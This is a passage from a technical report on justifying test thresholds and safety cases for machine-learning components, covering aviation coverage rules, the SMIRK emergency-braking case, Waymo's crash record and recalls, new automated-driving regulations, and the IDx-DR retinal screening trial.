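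The calculation is valid only if the encounters are independent and follow the operational profile. A fleet that drives only in one city in summer will stop finding new failures before it has encountered any caused by snow. The team also has to define a "new kind" of failure strictly. If it records a missed wheelchair user under "partly hidden pedestrians", the list of failures will seem complete too soon.

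### Comparison with an accepted system

If a similar system has a good safety record, a developer can adopt the thresholds it met in testing. For example, a clinic might have used a retinal classifier safely for years after testing it on at least 300 images from each camera model. The same minimum would be a sensible starting point for testing its replacement, provided the patients, cameras and clinical checks stay the same.

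This works for situation coverage, because "300 images per camera" means the same thing for both classifiers, but it works badly for mutation scores and neuron coverage, whose meaning changes with the network. The old system's record must also be long enough to be informative, and the developer should check that the record was due to the classifier and not to doctors who caught its mistakes.

### Convention: the example of aircraft software

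Aviation authorities accept DO-178C as guidance for developing aircraft software. It assigns software to one of five levels by the worst effect a failure could have. The coverage requirements below come from *DO-178C Guidance* by Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Required coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | As for B, plus 100% modified condition/decision coverage |
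| B | Hazardous | As for C, plus 100% of decision outcomes |
| C | Major | As for D, plus 100% of statements |
| D | Minor | 100% of requirements |
| E | No effect on safety | None |

Every level that requires coverage requires 100%, and severity changes only what the developer has to cover. Engineers therefore investigate every gap and don't have to explain why 95% would be safe but 90% would not.

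DO-178C doesn't convert these levels into failure rates for the software. Engineers can use the known failure rates of parts to calculate how often a mechanical or electronic system will fail, but a software fault is present in every copy from the start. Some summaries, including one by Rapita Systems, list a failure rate beside each level. These rates are limits on how often aircraft functions may fail, and 100% coverage doesn't show that the software meets them.

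The evidence that stricter coverage finds more faults is mixed. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) made 31,000 test suites by randomly choosing tests from the existing suites of five large Java programs. They measured each suite's effectiveness by the share of mutants it killed. Suites with higher coverage killed more mutants, but they also tended to contain more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and effectiveness was low to moderate. For one program, controlling for size reduced the correlation from at least 0.80 to almost zero. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted effectiveness no better than statement coverage.

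Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding untested code but is a poor target. They added that aviation's strictest coverage requirement "may increase expenses without necessarily increasing quality". Their results are weak evidence on that point, because few of their test suites came close to full coverage. They also chose tests at random, while aviation developers derive tests from the software's requirements.

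Six years later, Holmes co-authored a paper that rejects comparing only suites of the same size. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) points out that developers add tests to exercise more behaviour, and the suite grows as a result. They don't choose a size first and then fill the suite at random. Fixing the size can also make a good measure look useless. In one case, 91% of random suites containing a tenth of the available tests detected a real fault. Because so few suites missed it, even a perfect measure could not have had a correlation with detection above 0.56.

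Chen and colleagues compared ways of choosing tests, using 231 real faults. Tests chosen to increase coverage detected more faults than the same number chosen at random. The best approach was to reach full coverage first and then add tests that killed more mutants. Coverage is therefore a sensible early goal, but reaching it is not a good reason to stop testing.

Developers of machine-learning components can copy part of this convention by filling every cell of a situation grid and investigating every gap, with more factors and more images per cell as the severity rises. The number of images in a cell limits the detection rate that a test can demonstrate. If a detector finds all 30 pedestrians in a cell, the 95% lower bound on its detection rate there is 90%, and if it finds 300 out of 300, the bound is 99%. Requiring 100% neuron coverage would achieve little, since nobody can say which requirement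 an inactive neuron belongs to.

### How large a change should a robustness test allow?

Robustness benchmarks often limit perturbations to 8/255 to make results comparable, but that doesn't justify using the same limit in a safety case. The limit should come from measurements of the disturbance the developer is worried about.

The developer can measure sensor noise by photographing a still scene many times and calculating how much each pixel varies. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 brightness step by day and 4 at night. The limit applies to the largest change in any pixel, so it must be much larger than the typical noise. For a network with 150,528 input values and independent, normally distributed noise, the noise stays within 5.4 standard deviations at every pixel in about 99% of images. The limit is then 5.4/255 by day and about 22/255 at night, so the benchmark's 8/255 is more than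 enough by day but far too small at night.

A change in exposure needs a different kind of limit. If exposure varies by 10%, a pixel with brightness 250 changes by 25 and one with brightness 50 by 5. A limit of 25/255 per pixel would cover this, but it would also allow many patterns that no change in exposure could produce. It is better to vary the exposure itself, from 0.9 to 1.1 times its normal value, and test or prove that the model's output stays correct.

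To set a robustness limit for variation between scanners, a hospital can scan the same test object on every approved machine and choose a limit on brightness changes that covers 99% of the differences. Changes within the limit must also be too small to erase a faint lesion. If a lesion is ten brightness steps brighter than its surroundings, the limit must be below five, because darkening the lesion by five steps and brightening its surroundings by five would make them match. If the scanners differ by six steps, no single limit meets both conditions. The developer must then describe the scanner differences more precisely, correct for them or exclude some scanners.

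Once the limit has a physical basis, a required certified share also has a clearer meaning. Suppose a verifier certifies 80% of representative images at a limit that covers 99% of the noise. For those images, noise can cause an error at most 1% of the time. The proofs give no guarantee for the other 20%, so the total error rate could be as high as

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 20.8%

The true error rate may be far lower, but the proofs guarantee only this upper bound. To guarantee an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a developer would have to certify more than 99.9% of images at a limit that covers nearly all the noise, which is far beyond the results in the verification competition. For natural noise, a threshold for the error rate under random noise like the real sensor's is more useful. Requiring proofs is more practical for a short list of critical scenes, such as a pedestrian directly ahead at close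 range, where the developer can investigate every failure.

### Why the threshold has to come first

A developer who sees the results first can nearly always find a defensible threshold just below them. This is especially easy with indirect measures because they have many settings. Suppose the threshold for a mutation score is 0.80 and the tests kill 37 of 50 mutants, a score of 0.74. If the team then decides that four of the survivors are equivalent to the original and removes them, the score rises to 37 ÷ 46 ≈ 0.80 and meets the threshold.

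The four mutants may be equivalent, but the team had no reason to look as hard for mistakes that raised its score. The developer should therefore write down the formula, activation level, perturbation limit and rules for excluding mutants along with the threshold. If a threshold later proves wrong, the developer can change it, record the reason and collect new evidence.

### A template for justifying a threshold

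The template below records the reasoning behind a threshold. The invented entries are for the same pedestrian detector in two vehicles, and the threshold applies to the share of seeded faults that the tests detect.

| Entry | Lower risk: depot vehicle at 8 km/h | Higher risk: car in city traffic at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The vehicle fails to brake for a worker, who is probably bruised | The car fails to brake for a pedestrian, who may die |
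| Claim | The tests would probably reveal a serious fault | The tests would almost certainly reveal a serious fault |
| Measure | Detection rate for seeded faults | Detection rate for seeded faults, including some that affect only children or wheelchair users |
| Link to risk | At most 4 misses in 1,000 encounters, so the remaining probability of a serious fault may be 4% | At most 1 miss in 1,000 encounters, so the remaining probability of a serious fault may be 1% |
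| Threshold | 62.5% | 90.9% |
| Calibration data | 20 seeded faults, of which the tests must detect at least 17 | 51 seeded faults, of which the tests must detect at least 50 |
| Uncertainty | The 95% lower bound must reach the threshold | The same, plus a reviewer's check that the faults resemble those in earlier versions |
| Action on failure | Add test images, seed new faults and repeat; until then, keep workers out of the vehicle's path | Do not release; find out why the tests missed the faults, then repeat with new images and new faults |

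Two assumptions link the threshold to risk: a serious fault adds 50 misses per 1,000 encounters, and the developer reserves half of the permitted misses for faults that the tests overlook. For the city car, that half is 0.5 misses per 1,000, so the probability that a serious fault remains after testing can be at most 0.5 ÷ 50 = 1%. The earlier formula then gives the threshold, using a 10% probability of a serious fault before testing. The test set that detected 18 of 20 faults would be good enough for the depot vehicle but not for the city car.

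The threshold depends heavily on the assumed 10% probability of a serious fault before testing. If that probability is 30%, the threshold for the city car rises to 97.6%, and the tests would have to detect every one of 126 seeded faults. At 20 retrainings per fault, as in DeepCrime, the developer would have to train 2,520 faulty detectors.

Because every car runs the same software, the 1% is also the probability that the whole fleet has the fault. A regulator may find that risk harder to accept than a few isolated failures.

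A few thousand representative encounters would also reveal a fault that adds 50 misses per 1,000 encounters, without any seeding. Seeded faults are most useful for people and conditions that are rare in such a sample, such as wheelchair users at night.

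## How is the case made for an automated vehicle?

Few developers publish a complete safety case for a car. Borg and colleagues published one for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system they built in a simulator, along with the system's requirements, data, model and test results. SMIRK decides in five steps whether to brake.

1. A radar reports an object ahead.
2. If the car would reach the object in less than four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a neural network that looks for pedestrians.
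3. If the network finds one, a monitor checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
4. Simple rules check that the detection is physically possible. Pedestrians do not fly, for instance.
5. If every check succeeds, the car brakes at full power.

The hazard analysis found two hazards. The first is that the car fails to detect a pedestrian, who is then very likely to die, although the driver can still brake. The second is "ghost braking", when the car brakes for something that isn't a pedestrian. This can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

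The operational design domain is very narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings, in clear daylight. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a constant direction at less than 15 km/h. Excluding other traffic also rules out rear-end collisions, which are a large part of the danger of ghost braking.

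### SMIRK's requirements and results

Engineers who had not helped develop the model tested it on about 209,000 simulated images. The table shows four of the six performance requirements.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
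| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first row understates the detector's performance, because Borg and colleagues divide by all images, including those with no pedestrian. The detector found the pedestrian in 99.9% of the images that contained one when it ran alone, and in about 98% with the monitor.

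The 93% pedestrian detection target comes from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked it in a feasibility study and in simulated drives, and found that a detector can reach the target and that the simulated car brakes when it does. Their checks don't establish that missing 7% of pedestrians is acceptable, because the calculation used no accident rate or risk limit.

The requirement for five-frame sequences is more relevant to driving because it limits misses that come close together. The written requirement allows two or more misses in up to 1% of sequences, but the test report uses a limit of 3%. With the monitor switched on, SMIRK's result was 2.3%, which meets the limit in the test report but not the one in the written requirement.

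### The monitor and the road worker

A runtime monitor checks whether conditions during operation still match those assumed in the safety case. SMIRK's monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The less an image is like its training images, the worse the network rebuilds it. If the rebuilt image differs too much from the original, the software treats the object as an anomaly and doesn't brake for it.

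SMIRK needs the monitor because the detector mistakes simple shapes for people. The developers set the detector's confidence threshold to keep false positives within 0.1% on validation images, in which the only non-human object was a cylinder. On test images with cones and spheres, the rate was 0.42%. The monitor rejected every shape in the test sets.

It also rejected many pedestrians, raising the number missed within 50 metres almost 18-fold, from 165 to 2,927. Borg and colleagues checked the requirements separately for children, whom they considered the hardest group, and found that SMIRK met them. But their published counts show a bigger problem with another group. The verification images contain three human figures: a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker.

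| Figure | Missed by detector alone | Missed with monitor | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 74 | 87 | 13 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 | 203 |
| Road worker | 54 | 2,600 | 2,546 |

Nearly all the cases where SMIRK missed the child were at more than 80 metres, outside the range that the requirements cover. All the extra misses caused by the monitor were within 50 metres, and 92% of them involved the road worker. The three pedestrian figures appear in almost equal numbers of images, so about 30,900 of the images within 50 metres should come from the road worker's scenarios. SMIRK therefore missed him in about 8% of these images, which exceeds the 7% limit even though the average of 3.2% meets it.

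The training images contained no road workers, so the monitor worked as intended when it flagged something unfamiliar. The weakness is that once the monitor has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps treating it as an anomaly, whatever later images show. SMIRK could treat a person in a wheelchair the same way. Not braking when in doubt may be tolerable in a car with an attentive driver, but a driverless car would need another response, such as slowing down gently.

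What the monitor examines also affects how well it works. Borg and colleagues first gave it the whole image. This worked well for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone in the road made too little difference to the total. They then tried three ways of cropping the image around the detected object and kept the best. The monitor still couldn't reliably tell cylinders from people at close range, so SMIRK ignores the monitor when the object is within 10 metres. A car that must detect both fog and strange objects may therefore need two monitors.

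### Simulated drives

The team also tested the complete braking system. They listed values for six factors, including the pedestrian's appearance, speed and direction, which gave 2,430 combinations. They reduced these to 25 drives that together include every pair of values, added 13 drives with simple shapes, and repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10%.

SMIRK started to brake in all 25 original drives with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before the impact. Both drives count as passes because the requirement is only that the car starts to brake.

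The car never braked for a shape in the 26 drives that included one. Even if those drives were independent and representative, they would show with 95% confidence only that ghost braking happens in fewer than about 11% of such encounters. The drives are also weak evidence about the road worker. SMIRK passed all eight drives that included him, counting the repeats, but it would do so about half the time even if it failed in 8% of such drives.

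### Lessons from SMIRK

Borg and colleagues warn that a simulator limits the value of negative examples, meaning images of things that are not pedestrians. A camera on a real road incidentally records bins, signs, dogs and shadows, whereas the simulator contains only what engineers add. The team had to add cylinders before the detector could learn to tell shapes from people. The simulated radar was also simplified, with the same signature for all pedestrians and another for all shapes.

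The simulator's catalogue also limited which people could be simulated, as it had no girls or female road workers. The team chose a mix of men, women and children close to that in fatal Swedish pedestrian accidents, but increased the share of women for fairness. This is one of the few places where accident data influenced the case.

Another lesson is that the term "false positive" can mislead. The testers counted a detection as correct only if the detector's box and the true box overlapped by at least half of their combined area, so some false positives were distant children whom the detector had found but boxed badly. The car would have been right to brake for them. Borg and colleagues recommend training the whole team on such definitions, and they use "ghost braking" only for mistakes by the complete car.

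SMIRK's safety case relies on tests, which provide a form of situation coverage through the pairs of values and separate results for groups such as children and running pedestrians. The case doesn't include neuron coverage, a mutation score or formal verification. Borg and colleagues explain that testing is much more mature than formal verification for networks like theirs. They leave out attacks because ISO 21448 excludes them.

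### What each standard contributes

SMIRK's developers used ISO 21448 for the whole system and AMLAS for the trained model, and found that the two worked well together. A developer of a real automated car now has more documents to combine.

| Document | Current edition | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 | Controls hazards caused by faults in electronics and software |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Controls hazards caused by the limitations of a system that works as designed |
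| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Adapts both to AI, with requirements for data, training, testing and the safety argument |
| UL 4600 | 2023 | Lists what a safety case for a whole autonomous vehicle has to address |
| ISO/TS 5083 | 2025 | Covers the design, verification and validation of a whole automated driving system |

Suppose a car fails to detect a pedestrian at night. If a loose cable blanked the camera, ISO 26262 covers the hazard. If the camera worked but the scene was too dark, ISO 21448 covers it. If the training images included too few dark scenes, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the fault in the data. ISO/TS 5083 covers the rest of the car, including whether a lidar should have detected the pedestrian. UL 4600 prompts the developer to explain why all this is enough and to choose measurements that would reveal a mistake in the explanation.

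None of these five documents states how many pedestrians a detector may miss, so a developer who follows all of them must still argue for a number.

### Waymo's method

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and has published unusually detailed papers about its safety argument. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), the top claim is that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. Waymo's engineers sort hazards into three layers: the vehicle's architecture (such as a failed sensor), its behaviour in traffic (such as a badly judged turn), and its operation as a service (such as a passenger stepping out into a cycle lane).

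The safety case changes with each new version of the software. Before a release, engineers predict the new version's performance from simulation, closed-course tests and driving on public roads, and compare the prediction with acceptance criteria. After the release, they compare it with the software's actual performance. A large gap would cast doubt on the prediction method as well as the software. The papers describe this process but omit the full safety case and most of its numerical targets, so outsiders can judge the structure of the argument better than its strength. The papers don't use neuron coverage, mutation scores or robustness proofs as the basis for a release.

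One of Waymo's tests compares its software with a model of a human driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. In 2022 Waymo reported simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in which the model or the software replaced a driver responding to someone else's mistake. The model prevented 62.5% of the crashes and the software 75%. The model is a higher standard than an average driver. But Waymo built both the software and the model, and a simulated crash may leave out whatever made the real one hard to see.

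### Waymo's crash record

Waymo can also compare its cars with human drivers on real roads. A peer-reviewed paper by Kusano and colleagues (2025) covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. It reports 85% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury than the human benchmark, with a 95% interval from 39% to 99%. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less frequent. Waymo's own figures for 127 million miles, up to September 2025, show about 90% fewer serious crashes.

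These large differences are the best public evidence that an automated driving system is safer than the average driver on the same kind of road. Kusano and his co-authors mostly work for Waymo, but federal rules require the company to report its crashes, so outsiders can check the counts.

The human benchmark is harder to check, because drivers don't report every crash to the police. American safety officials estimate that about a third of injury crashes go unreported, and researchers correct for this. If the police record 100 human injury crashes and Waymo has 20 over the same distance, the reduction is 80% before the correction. If those 100 are 68% of the real total, the total is 147 and the reduction is 86%.

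The 2025 comparison has other limits that matter more to a safety case. It covers city streets but not motorways, and the distance driven is too short for a firm conclusion about deaths. Like other fleet totals, it mixes many software versions. It compares the cars with human drivers in general, not careful ones. A crash rate can also be very low even if the cars repeatedly do something dangerous that has not yet hurt anyone.

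### Recalls and investigations

Several incidents have exposed gaps in operators' safety arguments.

| Incident | What happened | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, October 2023 | A car from Cruise, a rival operator, hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over | California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles |
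| Phoenix, December 2023 | Two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck, which was on tow at an odd angle, within minutes | Waymo recalled 444 vehicles |
| Phoenix, May 2024 | A Waymo car hit a utility pole at low speed | Waymo recalled 672 vehicles |
| Atlanta and Austin, 2025 | Waymo cars drove past school buses that had stopped for children | Federal investigators opened a case, and Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles |

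Waymo's recalls were software updates, so the cars didn't have to go to a garage. Failures in a fleet are not independent, because the cars run the same software. The two cars that hit the towed truck made the same wrong prediction of how it would move.

In the Cruise incident, the car's worst behaviour came after the collision, when it pulled over, which was supposed to be the safe response. A safety argument that covers only the moments before a collision would miss this hazard. The school-bus violations hardly affect a crash rate, because passing a stopped bus usually causes no crash, but a single violation could kill a child.

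### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators to catch false claims in a safety case early. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the developer has evidence that the claim is false. For the claim that the car obeys school-bus signals, the indicator could be the number of stopped buses it passes, with a threshold of one.

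The claim about a pedestrian detector needs a statistical threshold. Suppose the safety case allows 1 miss in 1,000 encounters, and the fleet has 5,000 encounters a week. A detector exactly at the limit misses five pedestrians a week on average and misses ten or more in about 3% of weeks. Ten misses in a week would therefore be a reasonable trigger for an investigation, although weekly checks would raise a false alarm once or twice a year.

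Engineers also have to find out what the fleet failed to detect. If a camera first detects a pedestrian 20 metres away, they can replay the recording and check whether the person was already visible at 60 metres. They can also compare the camera's detections with the lidar's. Neither method counts a pedestrian whom every sensor missed throughout, so the measured miss rate may be too low where the danger is greatest. Reports from passengers, police and other road users can reveal some of these misses. In Austin, the school district's own bus cameras recorded many of the violations.

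### The UN regulation

In June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for automated driving, which make the safety case a central legal requirement. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the drafts, which apply to systems that do all the driving within their operational design domain, even if a person must be ready to take over. SMIRK would fall outside them because it only assists a driver.

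A manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It must submit a safety case of claims, arguments and evidence. It must also run a safety management system, a set of company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks. The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. An authority or a designated assessor reviews the case and checks whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions.

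After release, the manufacturer must monitor the cars and report significant safety events. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), each vehicle must also carry a recorder for safety-related data, and virtual test tools must meet credibility criteria. A safety case like SMIRK's would therefore need to show that the simulated radar and pedestrians resemble real ones.

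Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the regulations set no single pass mark for performance. A session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, confirms that the regulations depend more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on strict test methods. This suits a technology for which nobody can write a complete test, but it leaves the authority with a difficult judgement. The "competent and careful" standard does not specify a number, so a manufacturer could express it as a collision rate, as a reaction time in set scenarios, or through a model like Waymo's attentive driver, and each choice could give a different threshold.

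The forum adopted the same rules under two treaties, and The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains how they differ. Under a 1958 agreement, whose members include the European Union, Japan and Britain, countries that apply the rules must accept one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted for the rules under a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition, and each decides separately what to put into its own law. China's representative said that the country's national regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

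Mutual recognition saves manufacturers from repeating approvals, but a car approved after a weak review in one country can then reach the roads of many others. A common guidance document is supposed to reduce this risk by helping authorities interpret the requirements and evidence in the same way. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes it as a draft that still needed restructuring before a meeting in September 2026. Earlier that year, negotiators were still discussing how much documentation a safety case should contain.

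The rules under the 1958 agreement are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation takes effect around the end of January 2027.

### British and American law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. It requires the government to publish safety principles under which self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. Regulators can investigate incidents after release, fine the company, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The Act leaves the detailed evidence requirements to later regulations, but the Law Commissions, whose review led to the Act, recommended that companies submit a safety case. The government has planned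 to start the full system in the second half of 2027, with permits for smaller passenger services available earlier.

Under American federal law, by contrast, manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) intervenes afterwards if it finds a defect. Inside Global Tech reported that no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force as of May 2026. Companies therefore don't need federal approval of a safety case before they launch, although states such as California issue their own permits.

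Many existing standards assume a human driver. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) sought views on research into how 81 of them apply to new designs, particularly automated vehicles. Meeting these standards shows that the brakes and lights work, but not that the software recognises a pedestrian.

| | UN regulation | Britain | United States, federal |
|---|---|---|---|
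| Safety standard | Competent and careful human driver | Careful and competent human drivers | No specific standard for automated driving |
| Safety case before release | Required | Left to later regulations | Not required |
| Monitoring after release | By the manufacturer, with reports to the authority | By the company and the regulator | Crash reports, investigations and recalls |

The American position could change. NHTSA published the draft global rules for comment in January 2026, and its Federal Register notice lists a valid safety case among the requirements. Parties to the 1998 agreement are expected to start the process of adopting such rules, but they can decline in writing. Until the United States acts, its largest operators' safety cases remain mostly voluntary, and the main federal check comes after something has gone wrong.

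### When there is no separate detector

SMIRK's safety argument depends on a pedestrian detector with its own requirement. Some newer driving systems have no separate detector. A vision-language-action model, for example, takes in camera images and instructions in ordinary language, and produces driving actions and a written explanation. Because the model doesn't have to output pedestrian detections, engineers have no detector output on which to set a limit for missed pedestrians.

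*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* builds a partial safety case for SimLingo, a vision-language-action (VLA) model that drives in a simulator using one camera. The argument starts with what the whole system should do, listing five functions, such as reaching the destination and processing camera images properly, and nine driving situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing.

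The new hazard is the passenger's instruction. "Reverse" may be harmless in an empty car park and fatal with a pedestrian behind the car, so the researchers examine instructions separately in each situation. They offer two reusable patterns, one for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts safe ones. The car must accept safe instructions because it would never reach its destination if it refused them all. Accepting them can also matter for safety, for instance if a passenger sees a child running towards the road and tells the car to stop.

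Ordinary hazard analysis considers only what can go wrong, so the researchers added "safe events", which record what should happen when the car follows a suitable instruction. Nine situations and two kinds of instruction would give a tester at least 18 cells to fill. This is a useful start on situation coverage, but each cell contains many possible wordings, and an instruction such as "go now" at a junction can change from safe to deadly within a second.

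The patterns cover what a developer should claim more than how to prove it. The study gives no acceptable rate for obeying a dangerous instruction, and it leaves ambiguous and deliberately deceptive instructions to later work. It also doesn't report coverage, mutation scores, attacks or proofs. The goal that SimLingo "processes information properly" from its camera is too vague to test, whereas a conventional case would give a detection rate here.

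A developer could restore part of the missing evidence by training the model to mark pedestrians as a second output. But the model may mark a pedestrian correctly and still drive towards them, or brake for one it failed to mark, so a good score on that output wouldn't show that the car drives safely. The main evidence has to come from complete drives. If a drive ends in a collision, engineers have no separate detector to check first.

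## How is the case made for a medical-imaging system?

The developer of a diagnostic system can often run a trial in which every patient also gets an independent diagnosis, and then count the system's errors. The best-documented example is IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can blind people with diabetes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in April 2018. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. "Autonomous" means that no clinician has to check the images.

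A member of staff at an ordinary doctor's practice takes two photographs of each eye. The software checks their quality and prompts the staff member to retake them if necessary. Separate detectors then check for signs of retinopathy, such as bleeding and fatty deposits, and another trained model combines their outputs into one of two results. The first is that the patient has "more than mild" retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, and the second is that the patient should return for another test later.

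### A narrow intended use

Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the FDA's decision summary for the device of that name. Doctors may use the device only for adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with photographs from the Topcon NW400 camera. The FDA identified three risks: false alarms, missed cases, and operators who can't take good enough photographs. To control these risks, it required a hazard analysis, software tests, clinical performance data, operator training, warnings on the label and a protocol for later changes. These requirements now apply to every device of the same type.

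A narrow intended use makes a safety case easier to write. For example, a developer who specifies one camera doesn't have to show that the software works with any other. But the limit protects patients only if clinics stay within it.

### The trial

Between January and July 2017, 900 people with diabetes took part in a trial of IDx-DR at ten primary care practices. Staff who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training and then used IDx-DR. At the same visit, a certified photographer took wider, three-dimensional photographs with a different camera and scanned the retina to measure its thickness. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote, without seeing IDx-DR's result.

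IDx, the manufacturer, paid for the trial and employed one of the people who designed it. To limit the company's influence, an outside firm locked the software before the trial and kept the results from IDx until the data were final.

Of the 892 people who completed the procedures, 819 had both an IDx-DR result and a reference diagnosis. Of these, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and IDx-DR found 173 of them.

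| Measure | Goal | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |
| Patients who got a result | 80%, in the usability plan | 96.1% | 94.6% to 97.3% |

The percentages differ slightly from the raw counts because they come from a statistical model. The team recruited 319 people with signs of poor blood-sugar control to find enough cases, and adjusted the specificity to account for this.

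The interval for sensitivity starts at about 82%, so the trial doesn't establish that the true sensitivity is above the goal of 85%. The statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 77.5%. The goals, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, were the values the planners assumed when they calculated how many patients they needed. A system with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would find at least 173 of 198 cases in about one trial in five, while a system at 75% would do so in fewer than one in 10,000. A safety case should therefore quote the lower end of the interval, not the goal.

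The analysis excluded 73 people. Forty had no reference diagnosis, and the sensitivity falls to 80.7% on the most pessimistic assumption about them. The other 33 got no result from IDx-DR because of poor images, and ten of these had the disease. The label's instructions are to retest or refer such patients. If a clinic sent them home instead, the share of cases found would fall to 173 of 208, or 83%.

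### Where the goals came from

Abràmoff and colleagues say they based the goals on the expected number of participants and on regulatory requirements, after discussions with the FDA. Neither their paper nor the FDA's summary derives the 85% goal from how many people losing their sight would be acceptable. The paper does compare the result with the sensitivity of eye specialists who examined patients directly, which averaged 33%, 34% and 73% in three earlier studies.

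The developer of AEYE-DS, a retinal device that the FDA cleared in 2022, had different goals. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* lists them as a sensitivity above 82% and a specificity above 87%. Suppose 240 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, about the share in the IDx-DR trial. A system that just met IDx-DR's goals would miss 36 patients and raise 133 false alarms. One that just met AEYE-DS's goals would miss 43 and raise 99. If both pairs of goals are equally acceptable, about five false alarms are as bad as one missed case, a judgement that neither record states openly.

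The FDA based its reasoning on the consequences of the device's errors. A false alarm leads to an eye examination that the patient should have every year anyway. Retinopathy progresses slowly, so a case that the device misses may still be detected at a later screening.

The second point needs care because repeated tests may miss the same patients. In a separate study, operators photographed 24 patients ten times each, and 23 got the same result every time. This suggests that repeating the test on the same day would rarely correct a miss, so the chance of missing a case twice is probably higher than the 1.6% (0.126²) expected if misses were independent. A test a year later probably helps mainly because the disease has become easier to see. The trial offers some reassurance, since IDx-DR found 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed disease that threatened their sight.

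### What later studies found

Researchers have since tested IDx-DR in several ordinary clinical settings, with very different results. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* (Grzybowski, Brona and colleagues, 2024) used photographs from Polish diabetes clinics. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) tested inpatients at a German diabetes hospital. *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* reports on two years of routine screening.

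| Study | Patients | Without a result | Reference diagnosis | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 852 | 4% | Wider photographs by specialists | Sensitivity 87%, specificity 91% |
| Polish clinics | 758 | Excluded | Three graders, same photographs | Sensitivity 99%, specificity 69% |
| German hospital | 875 | 37% | Examination with dilated pupils | Of the patients graded, 54% correct, 41% too severe, 5% too mild |
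| Routine screening | 1,350 | 15% | Two specialists, same photographs | All 795 negative results confirmed |

The reference diagnosis probably explains much of the variation in sensitivity. Graders who look at the same photographs as the software can't see disease outside them. In the original trial, the reference photographs covered more than twice the area of the software's, and 25 of IDx-DR's 581 negative results were wrong. Abràmoff and colleagues give the larger area as one reason why an almost identical system had reached a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory. Sensitivity also depends on the grading scale. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence* describes a Dutch study in which IDx-DR's sensitivity was 91% under one scale and 68% under another. Human graders also disagree with each other. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, all three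 graders agreed on only 58% of eyes.

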